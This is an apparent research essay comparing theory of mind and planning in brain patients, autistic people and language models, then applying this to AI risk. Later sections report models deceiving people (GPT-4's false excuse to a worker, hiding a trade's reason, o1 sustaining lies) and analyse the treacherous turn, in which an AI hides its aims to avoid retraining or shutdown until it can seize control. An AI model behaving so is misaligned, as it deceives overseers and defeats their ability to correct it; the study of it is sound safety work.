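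A later version of the task didn't settle the question. *The automated windows task* (Russell, Hala and Hill, 2003) describes the task as a hybrid of executive function and theory of mind. With a simpler, automated procedure, autistic children did about equally well with no opponent, with an opponent they didn't have to deceive, and with an opponent they had to deceive. This time they did no worse than children with learning difficulties, but the task may have become too easy to reveal any differences.

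Hiding a penny in one hand is a different task, because the child doesn't have to point to a wrong place. In Baron-Cohen's 1992 study, *Out of sight or out of mind*, the hider had to avoid giving the guesser any clue to where the penny was. Only 2 of 15 autistic children managed this, compared with 10 of 15 children with learning difficulties and 13 of 15 much younger, typically developing children. The autistic children enjoyed keeping the penny out of sight, but didn't seem to treat the game as one of hiding information. One typical mistake is leaving the empty hand open. An urge to show the penny wouldn't explain that, so it looks more like a failure to consider what the guesser could infer.

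Sodian and Frith's explanation is therefore compatible with Russell's. A child can fail to deceive at either step, and the design of the game partly determines which.

### Deceiving without predicting the belief

Some people can deceive another person but can't say what the deception will make that person think. In one type of game, players hide an object and then lay a false trail or erase the real one. Bagnall and colleagues describe a study in which six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults misled their opponent, but only two of the six could correctly predict where the opponent would look. In a second study, ten of 12 autistic participants misled their opponent, and seven of those ten made the right prediction.

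Seven of the 16 successful deceivers couldn't predict the result of their own trick. They may have been following a rule, such as "put the footprints where the object isn't". But the prediction question is much like a false-belief task. A player who understood the opponent's mistake might still have answered with the object's real location, as W.B.A. did.

Adults can also learn to deceive from experience. A poker player might raise the bet on a bad hand because she expects the others to think it's a good one, or just because people have folded when she raised before. Van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues (2020), who give this example in *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, tested 27 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults with above-average intelligence. Each participant raced a computer opponent to a treasure on a small grid. The opponent couldn't see the treasure and moved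 in the same general direction as the participant. A participant could first move away from the treasure to lure the opponent onto a trap square, which had only one exit.

When this trick was the only way to win, the two groups used it about equally often. When it was optional but earned more points, the autistic adults used it more. They deceived less at the start of the game but improved faster. Then the roles changed, and the computer tried to trap the participants. Both groups avoided the trap in about six out of ten trials, but the autistic adults took longer on moves that avoided it than on moves that didn't.

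Van Tiel and colleagues suggest that the autistic adults learned how the opponent behaved and consciously reasoned from that. This is plausible, but the faster learning appeared only when participants were deceiving, and the slower moves only when they were avoiding deception. The participants also didn't take a separate test of theory of mind, so some of the autistic adults may have had no difficulty with it. Bagnall and colleagues also point out that the opponent was a program with no beliefs. The experiment is better evidence about how someone could deceive without much theory of mind than about whether these participants did.

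### Telling a lie and keeping it up

Outside competitive games, many autistic children seem able to tell simple lies. In a common experiment, a tester leaves a child alone with a hidden toy, asks them not to look, and later asks whether they did. In a 2011 study by Annie Li and colleagues, 14 of 15 autistic children lied about it, but when the tester then asked what the toy was, only one of the 14 pretended not to know. In a 2019 study by Ma and colleagues, eight of 16 autistic children lied, and five of the eight kept up the pretence.

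Typically developing children did better at this second stage in both studies, although another study found no difference between the groups. The second question is harder because the child has to think about what the tester believes about the child. If the tester thinks the child never looked, the child shouldn't be able to name the toy. This has the structure of a second-order belief. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reports that earlier research linked telling the lie to first-order false-belief understanding and keeping it consistent to second-order understanding.

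The evidence for autistic children is less clear. In Li's study, second-order understanding was related to keeping up the lie only in the typically developing group. Second-order tests may measure memory as much as theory of mind. Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill (1999), in *What Do Executive Factors Contribute to the Failure on False Belief Tasks*, suggest that the extra difficulty of these tests comes from having to hold one representation inside another in working memory, which they think tower puzzles also require. In Ma's study, autistic children with better working memory tended to be better at lying about the toy (a correlation of 0.7, but only marginally significant in such a small group).

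Polite lies are easier to maintain because people seldom question them. When Li's team gave children a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it, most of the autistic children said they did, and were as convincing as the other children. In a separate study, three autistic children learned to tell such lies within a few sessions of rules, role-play and feedback. It isn't clear how much they understood about the giver's feelings.

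Autistic adults also lie in everyday life. *Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults* reports no difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in how often they lie or whom they lie to, though the autistic adults expected to find lying harder and were less confident of getting away with it. In autobiographical accounts, autistic adults described choosing when to reveal their diagnosis, or disguising it. They might have to keep this up for months or years, but the accounts don't show whether people with poor theory of mind or poor planning could do so.

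### Training, illness and the role of planning

In 2015, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether theory of mind makes children able to lie, which correlations can't show. They taught mental-state concepts to three-year-olds who had failed to lie in a game. These children began to deceive consistently, and more than children who were taught physical concepts instead. So at least some of them had probably failed to lie because they lacked this understanding, rather than because they were honest.

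The understanding of other minds that deception needs may be quite basic. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, starting when they were nearly four. Children lied more later on if they had better inhibition, or if they understood that people want different things and that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it. False-belief understanding and working memory didn't predict later lying. To deny eating a biscuit, for example, a child may only need to understand that someone who didn't see it happen may not know.

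More elaborate lies may require more theory of mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, found that children with better false-belief understanding were more likely to lie to help someone else win a prize, but the study tested the children only once.

Theory of mind is reliably but not universally linked to lying. *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations* cites two meta-analyses that found a robust relationship in non-autistic children and adolescents, while studies of autistic children find one only intermittently. Bagnall and colleagues describe the relationship between lying and executive function as positive but modest. Neither relationship is strong enough to predict whether a particular child will lie, and a child who can lie well may prefer not to.

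The best-known clinical evidence concerns Parkinson's disease. In 2009, Nobuhito Abe and colleagues found that patients had more difficulty than healthy people giving deceptive answers, and that this difficulty was related to reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that some patients' reputation for honesty comes partly from problems with executive function. But Costa and colleagues found that patients with executive problems also did poorly on faux pas tests, so trouble with theory of mind could have contributed to their difficulty with deception.

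None of this is direct evidence about planning. Bagnall and colleagues describe one study that did measure planning, in which autistic children gave deceptive yes-or-no answers to a computer opponent. Those who were better at planning answered faster but no more accurately. We would expect this if a single lie needs little planning, though the study did not test lies that take weeks to carry out.

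### Which forms of deception survive

The evidence for the following judgements varies widely in quality. The first two entries in the last column have the strongest experimental support. Most of the middle column and all of the bottom row are inferences from the steps that each deception requires.

| Form of deception | With poor planning | With poor theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Simple denial or polite lie | probably survives | often survives |
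| Trick on a predictable opponent | probably survives if it takes few moves | can survive if the person learns a rule |
| Lie that must withstand questions | probably survives for a short time | often breaks down |
| Deception kept up for months | probably breaks down | probably breaks down once someone is suspicious |

"Poor planning" here means poor planning without other cognitive impairments. Someone who also has weak inhibition may fail at even the simplest lie, and someone who also has a poor memory may contradict themselves within minutes.

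G.T. and B.M. illustrate the difference, although nobody tested how well either could lie. G.T. explained double bluffs perfectly, so she could probably have worked out what to say to mislead someone. But she spent eight of ten minutes on one task, so she is unlikely to have managed six months of missing salaries and inconvenient phone calls. B.M. could have organised the mornings and the money, but when his wife said, "Busy at the office, I suppose?", he would have had difficulty recognising that she no longer believed him.

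The man hiding his job loss would therefore probably fail if he lacked either theory of mind or the ability to plan. But a deception that nobody questions could last for years on one fixed routine, and in other cases an accomplice could do the planning.

### Why planning tests don't measure strategy

The Tower of London measures only part of strategic competence, which is the ability to pursue a goal against obstacles or opponents. The participant can see every ball, knows all the rules and has a picture of the goal. A participant who moves a ball to the wrong peg can correct the mistake in a move or two, whereas a liar who gets caught may never be believed again. The problem also takes only minutes, while a business rivalry or political campaign can last for years.

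The biggest omission from these planning tests is an opponent who responds. A five-move tower solution is a single sequence that works every time. If an opponent has two possible replies after each of five moves, the game can go $2^5 = 32$ ways, and a complete plan has to cover them all. Zoo Map and Six Elements also lack an opponent who reacts to what the participant does.

Looking ahead against an opponent doesn't always require theory of mind. A chess player can assume the opponent will find the best reply, and choose the move that works out best against that reply. Both players can see the whole board, so a player can play fairly well by considering what the opponent *could* do. The opponent's beliefs matter more when information is hidden, as in poker or the penny game.

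In the penny game, suppose that the hider chooses the left hand with probability $p$, independently each time. A guesser who notices the bias will always pick the likelier hand, and will win with probability

$$\max(p, 1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = 1/2$, so the hider's safest approach is to choose at random. Using each hand half the time isn't enough, because a hider who strictly alternates left and right also does that, and a guesser who spots the pattern will win every round.

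When Baron-Cohen's participants had to guess, four of the 15 autistic children pointed to the same hand every time. An opponent who noticed could beat them in every round by hiding the object in the other hand. They could have protected themselves by tossing a coin to choose a hand, which requires neither theory of mind nor planning and wins half the time on average. To win more often than that against a hider with a habit, a player has to find the habit, either by thinking about what the hider expects or by keeping track of past rounds.

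The opponent in Van Tiel's treasure game is completely predictable. Once participants had learned its rule, they could plan around it much as they would plan around the discs in a tower puzzle. A human opponent who had fallen into the same trap five times would probably stop following. Participants would then have to work out what their opponent now suspected, and perhaps go straight for the treasure because the opponent expected another trick.

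B.M.'s normal planning scores are therefore poor evidence that he could outmanoeuvre a rival, and G.T.'s low Six Elements score doesn't show that she would lose a short game of bluff. Deception and strategic competence may not be fully separable even if theory of mind and planning are, because long deceptions need planning and strategies against people often depend on what those people believe.

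## Do language models show the same separation?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because they answer in words, researchers can give them many of the tests that people take. Some models have passed tests of theory of mind and failed tests of planning, as G.T. did. But models can also fail a test for reasons that wouldn't affect a person.

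### Clinical tests on early chatbots

*Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* (Loconte, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) gave four models tests that Italian clinicians use to assess frontal-lobe function. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the theory-of-mind test, a model had to explain why characters in 13 stories behaved as they did, and a score below 12 counted as impaired. The planning test was a version of the Tower of London that described the balls and pegs in words.

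| Model | Theory of mind | Tower of London | Inhibition (Hayling test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | impaired (9/13) | 7/36 | impaired |
| GPT-4 | normal | 8/36 | normal |
| Claude 2 | normal | 2/36 | normal |
| Llama 2 | mildly impaired | 0/36 | normal |

GPT-4 had the profile closest to G.T.'s, with normal results on everything except planning. Claude 2 also combined normal theory of mind with very poor planning, though it had some trouble recognising sadness, anger and envy. GPT-3.5 did badly on both abilities and often failed to notice absurd statements. Llama 2 was weak on most of the tests, perhaps partly because only 0.11% of its training text was in Italian. No model had B.M.'s opposite profile.

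Claude 2 did better than GPT-3.5 on theory of mind and worse on planning, which technically meets Shallice's requirement that the scores cross over. But the planning difference means little, because both Tower of London scores are very low and a five-point gap can come from just two problems.

An inability to plan may not explain why the models failed the Tower of London. They lost most of their points by proposing illegal moves. A person can see where the balls are after each move, but the models had to keep track of them in text. GPT-3.5 made mistakes even when describing a single arrangement of balls. GPT-4 described it correctly and still scored only 8, so misunderstanding the layout can't fully explain the failures. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the models lacked a way to check each proposed move against the rules.

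### Planning what to tell someone

A model could do better at explaining a story than at solving a puzzle, or the reverse, for reasons unrelated to theory of mind or planning, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used a single game that requires both abilities and varied how much information participants had about the other player's mental state.

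In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, and the target starts with information on only five of the nine. If the persuader reveals the right two of the missing four, the target switches to the persuader's favourite proposal, but if the persuader reveals all four, it chooses a different one. The persuader can't lie, so winning depends on knowing what to leave out. The target is a program that picks whichever proposal best fits its preferences, given the information it has. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information.

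In the easier version, the persuader can see what the target knows and prefers, and can win with a single message. In the harder version, the persuader has to learn this by asking. Moore and colleagues compared people with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared a later reasoning model, o3, with the same human results.

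| Persuader | Wins when the target's mind is visible | Wins when it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 10% or 18% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

The 2025 paper gives conflicting figures for o1-preview in the harder version, but its score there wasn't significantly above the 10% the researchers allowed for chance. The human scores are also hard to interpret. People played up to five games each, and some won none while others won all of them. Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully understand the instructions, so the 22% probably underestimates what people can do when they know the target's preferences.

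Models that don't reason at length, such as GPT-4o, won no more than 20% of games even in the easier version. Extended reasoning seems to have helped o1-preview work out which facts to reveal, but it didn't help when the target's preferences were hidden, because o1-preview rarely asked about them. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and often revealed too much.

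When Moore and colleagues showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, it won 60% of the time in the harder version. When it had to choose on each turn between revealing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the results suggest that o1-preview could use the answers if it asked for them.

The failure to ask could come from a problem with either theory of mind or planning. Moore and colleagues originally argued that o1-preview lacked a causal understanding of minds, because anyone who knows that choices come from beliefs and desires should think to ask about them. In the 2026 paper, they accept that trouble with planning over several steps or with working memory could also explain the results. G.T. also had the most trouble with open-ended tests. But the model can also learn from a menu of questions about the target's preferences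 that those preferences matter, so its improvement with the menu doesn't show which ability was missing.

### Persuading people without asking

o3 did much better against people. In one experiment, people played the target using preferences that the researchers had assigned to them. Even when these preferences were hidden from the persuader, o3 persuaded 51% of targets, while human persuaders persuaded 34%. When the targets used their own preferences, o3 persuaded 43% and human persuaders 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But o3 was clearly above chance both times, even though it asked an average of less than one question per game about what the target knew or wanted.

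The model may have had less need to ask about people's preferences because they sometimes volunteered them, for example by asking which option would do the most for the environment. People may also have gone along with the persuader when two options seemed equally good, whereas the program always kept its first choice.

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have done in the games with assigned and hidden preferences. The information that o3 revealed would have persuaded the program in only 2% of these games, as would the information that human persuaders revealed. So people, too, were mostly winning without finding the exact combination of facts that the program required. These results call for some caution because the researchers excluded 182 of the 413 games, in which the target's initial choice didn't match the assigned preferences.

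Changing someone's mind is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, in both people and models. Some of the autistic participants who laid false trails couldn't predict where their opponent would look, and o3 too may have relied on methods that usually work. But its failure against the program doesn't rule out that it used the beliefs and preferences people revealed to it.

### Creating beliefs through action

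In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) removed the conversation and had models create beliefs in characters by moving the characters and objects between rooms. This reverses the Sally and Anne test, because the participant has to arrange the deception. For example, to make Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, a model could put the clock there while he watches, send him out of the room, and then move it. Harder goals involved several beliefs at once, or what one character believes about another's beliefs.

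Slater and colleagues gave 600 of these tasks to six models and divided the same 600 among 40 people. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse than the people, but not significantly. The comparison is rough because people moved things around on a screen and had to pass two practice tasks to take part. The people's performance also varied less than the models' between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

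The models also took a version with no planning, in which they read a story and answered questions about who believed what. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on this version. On tasks involving false beliefs, its odds of success when it had to act were about an eighth of its odds when it only had to answer questions. For example, a success rate of 80% on the questions would correspond to about 33% when it had to act.

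This is some of the clearest evidence of a separation, because the two versions involve the same beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often work out who believed what without being able to bring those beliefs about. Acting is harder partly because a move that achieves one part of the goal can undo another, so the order of the moves matters. For GPT-5, Slater and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions, though their strict threshold (p < 0.001) could have missed a small one. The gap may therefore shrink or disappear as models improve.

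All the models and the people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues see this as encouraging for safety, but it probably doesn't mean that the models were reluctant to deceive. Creating a false belief is harder because the participant has to control what a character doesn't see as well as what they do see. People showed the same pattern even though they knew it was only an exercise.

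None of the experiments described here tested a model released in 2026 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out in 2025), so they can't show whether the newest models are still worse at creating beliefs in others than at answering questions about beliefs.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers have also disagreed about how well reasoning models plan when no other minds are involved. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with increasing numbers of discs. Any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes at least 31 moves, almost every time. But its accuracy fell to nearly zero at about eight discs, which take at least 255 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning,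 although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models may have been avoiding a very long answer. Models produce text in fragments called tokens, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten. At that rate, the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc solution do not.

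The eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, however, so the token limit itself can't explain why the models failed there. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early anyway. When someone else tried to repeat the experiment, one model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the test was small.

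Occasional slips could also make a model fail at long puzzles even if it knew how to solve them. If it gets each move right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the shortest solution for $n$ discs is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the chance of success is 73% for five discs and only 8% for eight. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than 73% with five discs. If it succeeded 95% of the time, the same error rate per move would give it about a 66% chance with eight discs, much higher than the near-zero accuracy that Shojaee and colleagues found. So something else must have gone wrong on the longer puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later paper in the dispute, reported that the models managed the early moves but then broke rules or repeated earlier positions.

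Neither side's results are good evidence of how well models plan. A model that writes the program may be reproducing the puzzle's well-known pattern rather than working it out. A model that has learned the pattern but loses its place after 100 moves has failed to carry out a plan, which is different from failing to make one.

In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who can be left with whom. Lawsen points out that the versions with six or more pairs were impossible to solve, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. If so, the models' success with five discs in the Tower of Hanoi may have owed more to familiarity than to looking ahead.

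### Do the abilities vary together across models?

The same kind of training may improve both abilities. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave reasoning models the Sally and Anne test, several Strange Stories and some new stories. Because models might have seen the published versions in training, the new stories included small changes of the kind that had made GPT-3, an earlier model, fail. The reasoning models were less affected by such changes. De Haan and colleagues think the models were finding the right answer more reliably, not reasoning about minds in a new way. Extended reasoning also seems to have helped o1-preview plan what to reveal when it could see the target's preferences.

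If training of this kind improves many abilities at once, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. In 2023, David Ilić looked for this pattern in the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. He found that a single general factor, in effect a score for overall ability, accounted for 85% of the variance. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who studied 29 models on 27 tasks the same year, found that three factors explained the scores better than one. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

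Neither analysis was designed to compare theory of mind with planning, so the correlation between the two could be higher or lower than the general factor suggests. The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals and would have similar scores even if the abilities were largely unrelated.

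A strong general factor in language models' test scores is evidence that theory of mind and planning are correlated across models, but not that a model needs one to use the other. Larger models with more training data could be better at both for separate reasons.

Even a very high correlation between theory of mind and planning scores allows exceptions. If the scores were normally distributed across models with a correlation of 0.85, about 7% of models would have scores at least one standard deviation apart. If such exceptions are real, as GPT-4's results in Loconte's tests may be, they show that the two abilities can separate in use, however rarely this happens.

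Researchers could test this more directly by switching off different parts of one model, much as a stroke damages parts of a brain, and retesting both abilities each time. If they could remove most of the model's theory of mind without affecting its planning, and vice versa, the two would be separable in that model, even if every undamaged model was equally good at both.

### Deception and task length since 2023

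The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). In May 2026, it reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

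Reports of deception go back to the beginning of this period. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that in an earlier test the model had given a hired worker a false excuse to hide that it was a program. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that in a simulated company GPT-4 had hidden the real reason for a trade from its manager. In December 2024, Apollo reported that the reasoning model o1 often kept up a deception when questioned about it.

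A model with a time horizon of a few minutes could therefore make a false statement that served a goal, as we would expect if a single lie needs little planning. The report about o1 came later and involved a more capable model, which fits the idea that keeping up a lie is harder than telling one.

However, the comparison makes deception seem to emerge early, because a single incident is enough for a report, while METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. GPT-4 may occasionally have completed tasks much longer than its 3.5-minute horizon. A fairer comparison would measure how often each model can deceive someone for a minute, an hour or a day.

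The reports also depend on when people looked for deception and how they tested for it, so they don't show when models first became capable of it. A single false excuse also doesn't show that a model represented what the worker believed, because models learn from text full of excuses and GPT-4 could have reproduced a suitable one.

METR's tasks mostly involve software and rarely include an opponent, so they don't fully measure strategic competence. A model might work on a program for hours and still be easy to outmanoeuvre in a negotiation. In some other kinds of AI, strategic skill came before the ability to deceive. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue couldn't lie, but it beat the world champion in 1997, long before language models could make up an excuse.

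## Does separability in people mean there is no fixed order in AI?

People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether a system with harmful aims would reveal them while it was still weak. If it did, its developers could retrain it or shut it down, but if it could hide them until it was strong, its earlier good behaviour would be little evidence of its aims. The human evidence seems relevant because if theory of mind and planning don't need each other in people, perhaps an AI system could acquire either deception or strategic competence first.

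### Hidden aims or early failures

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and then, "without warning or provocation", turns on people once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. In his story, accidents with driverless cars and military robots become rarer as the systems improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, see only good behaviour, and release it. They are wrong to rely on the earlier trend, because more intelligence makes a weak system safer but a strong one more dangerous.

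In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) divide the process into three stages. At first the system can do only simple tasks, so it doesn't matter that its values differ from people's. Later it realises that people would reprogram it if they noticed the difference, and it learns to pretend. Finally it takes control and pursues its real aims.

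The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that the pretence would work. In a review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to expect one. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he argues that a system that learns human values through experience, as its intelligence grows towards the human level, will probably adopt them sincerely. In an essay on the website of the think tank IEET, he reasons that a system with little computing power to spare should find it easier to have human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets complicated. Baum and colleagues take him to mean that a system with bad values would reveal them before it could deceive anyone about them. They called this view, which Goertzel hadn't named, the "sordid stumble".

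The IEET essay also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore. Suppose someone tells an AI system to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks a system capable of going so wrong would have made similar mistakes much earlier, such as writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

One of Bostrom's examples shows how a treacherous turn can happen without any earlier deception. A system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do that is to be helpful and earn money, so it passes every test. Later it works out that it could achieve its goal by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. It has not misunderstood any instruction, and if it is already too strong to stop by then, it has no need to deceive anyone.

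Baum and colleagues include the dispute in a model of the risk of catastrophe, which multiplies several probabilities together. One of them, $P_3$, is in effect the chance that people fail to contain the system. They average the estimates that follow from Bostrom's view ($P_B$) and Goertzel's ($P_G$), using weights that add up to one:

$$P_3 = W_B P_B + W_G P_G$$

Suppose containment fails 80% of the time if Bostrom is right and 20% if Goertzel is (these figures are invented). Weighting the two views equally gives a 50% chance of failure. Raising Bostrom's weight to 0.7 gives 62%, which increases the overall risk by about a quarter if nothing else changes. Even modest evidence about who is right would therefore be useful.

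### From patients to machines

In Bostrom's main scenario, a system can deceive people convincingly before it is strong enough to defeat them openly. On the early-failure view, bad behaviour shows before the deception becomes convincing. Someone could use the patients to argue that neither sequence is guaranteed:

1. In people, theory of mind and planning can each fail while the other survives.
2. Deception depends on theory of mind, and strategic competence depends on planning.
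3. The abilities of AI systems divide in the same way.
4. Therefore, an AI system could acquire either deception or strategic competence first.

This conclusion is only about what is possible. One order could still be much more common than the other.

The claim about people has the best support, although the failures in B.M. and G.T. were only partial. Partial failures may be enough for this argument, because overseers mainly need to know whether one ability can get well ahead of the other.

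The link between the human abilities and the AI ones is weaker. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model to get high ratings, and customers give higher ratings when the model tells them their refund is on its way. Training could then make the model say this whether or not it is true. The model would systematically produce false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome, which counts as deception in an AI system, but it wouldn't need to represent what any customer believes. If deception can arise this way, it could appear before a model passes any test of theory of mind, and evidence from patients like B.M. can't help us predict when. Strategic competence also depends on more than planning, since a system that negotiates with suppliers has to consider what they know.

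Tests give some support to the claim that AI abilities divide in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was better at answering questions about false beliefs than at creating them. But a stroke can impair one ability and spare another because different parts of the brain do different work, and a language model might not divide its work in the same way.

### Language and thought as a precedent

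Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, used evidence from patients to interpret what language models can and can't do. They distinguished formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). Functional competence draws on other abilities, including reasoning, knowing facts and understanding other people.

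In people, other cognitive abilities can survive the loss of language. Patients with global aphasia have lost nearly all their ability to speak and understand language, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic and cope with complicated social situations. People with semantic dementia can still speak, but they lose general knowledge, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange, and this loss shows up even on tests that use pictures. Brain scans of healthy people also support this separation, because the regions that respond to language don't respond to arithmetic, logic or reasoning about other people's mental states.

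Mahowald and colleagues concluded that fluent language isn't evidence of good reasoning, and that poor reasoning doesn't make something a bad model of language. Researchers should therefore test language and reasoning separately. The paper's examples come from models that are now several years old. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones.

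They also went well beyond the advice about testing, speculating that a model would need separate mechanisms for language and thought to use language as people do. They accept, though, that a system without this division could in theory behave the same way. *Large Language Models* (2023) finds the distinction between the two kinds of competence useful whether or not it has a basis in the brain. But whether models have separate mechanisms has to be studied in models, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) does this by examining their internal workings.

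*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that language and thought may use different mechanisms in adults even if they didn't develop separately. Mahowald and colleagues' own evidence supports this. Adults with severe aphasia can still reason about other people, but children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. Theory of mind and planning could be related in a similar way, and we couldn't tell from patients like G.T.

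The history of language models is another reason to be cautious about inferring the order of AI abilities from separability in people. Some of the patients could think without language, and others could speak without much knowledge, so their cases give no reason to expect either ability to come first. Yet language models had good grammar well before they could reason reliably. Mahowald and colleagues attribute the models' grammar to their training to predict the next word. Grammar helps predict almost every word, while the ability to add three-digit numbers rarely helps.

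This order isn't fixed for all AI, since pocket calculators could add long before any computer could write a decent paragraph. But it was fairly regular among systems trained in the same way. The same could be true of deception and strategic competence. Deep Blue shows that a machine can have strategic skill without deception, but developers training a language model need to know what usually happens in language models.

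### What the patients can establish

The best argument for using the human evidence is that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of strict necessity. If planning as such consists partly of working out what others think, then no mind, human or machine, should be able to plan well without being good at that. B.M. is therefore a counterexample for machines as well as people, even though his brain is nothing like a computer.

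G.T. is a weaker counterexample to the reverse claim, that a mind must be able to manage several tasks to understand bluffs and lies. Together, the two cases rule out one possible reason to expect a fixed order, that a high level of one ability requires a high level of the other. They don't rule out that one ability requires a basic form of the other, because neither patient had completely lost an ability.

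Unlike a child, an AI system can also gain an ability when developers connect it to another program. Mahowald and colleagues describe language models that can call separate programs, including calculators and planners. A company could connect a planning program to a model that already deceives people, or add a persuasive language model to a system that already plans well. The order in which the system gained these abilities would then depend on which part the company added last, even if a single system that learned everything from scratch would always gain them in the same order.

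### Learning, shared training and long deceptions

The argument's main weakness is that it moves from how people use these abilities to how they acquire them. Pellicano's study of autistic children is more relevant to acquisition than G.T.'s case, but its planning puzzles were short, and no study has shown which ability typically developing children acquire first.

Findings about people may not apply to AI, even clear evidence of a fixed order in children. Suppose psychologists proved that children need inhibition to form the concept of belief. A language model might still form that concept without inhibition, because it learns from stories that describe what Sally believes as well as where the marble is.

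Another objection is that training may improve both abilities at once. Suppose a developer tests a model every six months, and the model becomes able to deceive its testers in month 10 and to outmanoeuvre them in month 12. It fails both tests in month 6 and passes both in month 12. Deception came first, but it gave the developer no warning because no test took place in the two months between.

One reply is that developers often train models for particular purposes. Mahowald and colleagues note that extra training on a task, or on related material, often improves functional skills. Training on long software projects might improve planning more than deception, while training on sales conversations might do the reverse. If so, the order would depend partly on what developers chose to train, and more frequent testing could reveal that order. Either kind of training might instead improve both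 abilities about equally.

The objection about long deceptions is the hardest to answer, because it doesn't depend on how people or machines learn. If keeping up a lie for six months requires planning six months ahead, no system can do it before it can plan that far. But this fixes the order only between long deceptions and the planning they require. A system could plan well enough to protect its cover story and still be much too weak to defeat its overseers.

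Hiding an aim might also take less planning than other long deceptions. The man who pretended to his wife that he still had a job had to invent somewhere to go every morning, while an AI system waiting for a chance to act on its aim can just keep doing its job.

Goertzel's point about a web of lies has a similar limit. If every lie has to be consistent with every other, then $n$ lies create

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

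pairs that could contradict each other. Ten lies create 45 pairs and 100 lies create 4,950, so a system that lied about everything would soon be in trouble. But the system in Bostrom's main scenario really is helpful while it is weak. It may need only one important lie, about what it would do with more power, and nearly everything else it says can be true.

Goertzel could answer that the system still has to know how a trustworthy system would behave in every situation, and that learning this is most of what it takes to acquire good values. This is a good reason to doubt that very limited systems could fake good values, but it is less convincing for a language model. Developers already train language models to recognise what people would approve of, and a model could learn this without coming to care about it.

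### What an observer would see

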